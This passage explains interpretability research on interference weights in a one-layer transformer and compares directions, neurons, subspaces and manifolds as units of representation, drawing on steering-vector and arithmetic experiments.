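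Anthropic researchers call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied them in toy models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026) identified them in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It rewrote this model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, output words and 4,096 learned features that stand in for the MLP.

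One of the model's tasks was to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where "E" comes after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output favoured "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. A researcher who read the weights from largest to smallest would start with a connection that can only make the model's predictions worse.

The study scored weights in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when one removes the weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the output probabilities, and for a weight that adds a to the logit of one word with probability p, it equals

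½ a² p(1 − p)

averaged over the text. If a is 2, the effectiveness is 0.375 when the word has a probability of 0.25, but only 0.0002 when the probability is 0.0001. This is why the weight to "utions" could be large and still matter little. Other parts of the model had already made the word very unlikely.

Large weights can also cancel each other out. One feature fired on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text. A second path through attention carried nearly the opposite signal, so the sum was roughly constant and carried almost no information.

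Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. But the remaining description was still long. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take about 45 million. Both numbers exceed the original model's parameter count.

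The researchers suspect that a better set of units would need fewer connections. Some of their learned features were polysemantic, so their list of features was imperfect. That objection doesn't apply to the weight from "IN" to "utions", because it connects two tokens, which need no dictionary. However, the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and further training might have removed some of the harmful weights. Interference is also a problem for the neuron studies. Neurons are connected through the same narrow residual stream, so the connections between them should contain interference even if every neuron has one clear meaning.

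### Directions, neurons, subspaces and manifolds

The candidate units make different predictions, which experiments can test without settling in advance what a feature is.

| Unit | Prediction | A result that fits | A result that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | A longer vector strengthens the same concept, and the sum of two vectors combines their concepts | Steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects | One vector steered four tasks at four lengths |
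| Neuron | Each pole contributes one concept, whatever makes it fire | About 1% or fewer of sampled cases mixed two unrelated concepts | Changing a fact usually takes many neurons |
| Subspace | Training runs agree on what a group of latents spans but not on the latents | Bilinear autoencoders agreed by over 90% on subspaces | Some blocks held up to three separate straight features |
| Manifold | Ordinary inputs produce values between the known ones, with intermediate behaviour | Neighbouring character counts blur together along a curve | Weekdays form seven separate clusters |

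The four tasks come from *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, in which Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector to do a different task at each of four strengths. This contradicts the idea that a vector's length expresses how strongly a concept is present. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered one task well but steered towards an unrelated third task when added together, which contradicts the idea that adding vectors combines their concepts.

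A deliberate search produced these vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, training can find inputs that a network handles in unusual ways, and ordinary text may never produce anything like them. The vectors show that later layers don't have to treat directions as units, but not that the model normally uses a vector's length to switch between concepts, as the onion networks of Csordás and colleagues did.

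Subspaces and manifolds are more compatible than the table may suggest, because a manifold lies in a subspace. The subspace is where the information is, and the manifold is the set of points in it that occur. Replacing the whole subspace can change a concept correctly even if the manifold's shape is unknown, but setting an intermediate value requires knowing the shape. Weekdays are better described as seven clusters in a plane than as a full circle or seven unrelated directions.

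A single calculation can also involve both neurons and manifolds. When Llama 3.1 8B added numbers in experiments by Feucht and colleagues, the inputs lay on circles in the residual stream, and 28 neurons in layer 18 did most of the adding. The circles describe what one layer passes to the next, and the neurons carry out a step that changes it. A list of features would break up the circles if it contained only directions, and would not show that the numbers lie on circles if it contained only neurons.
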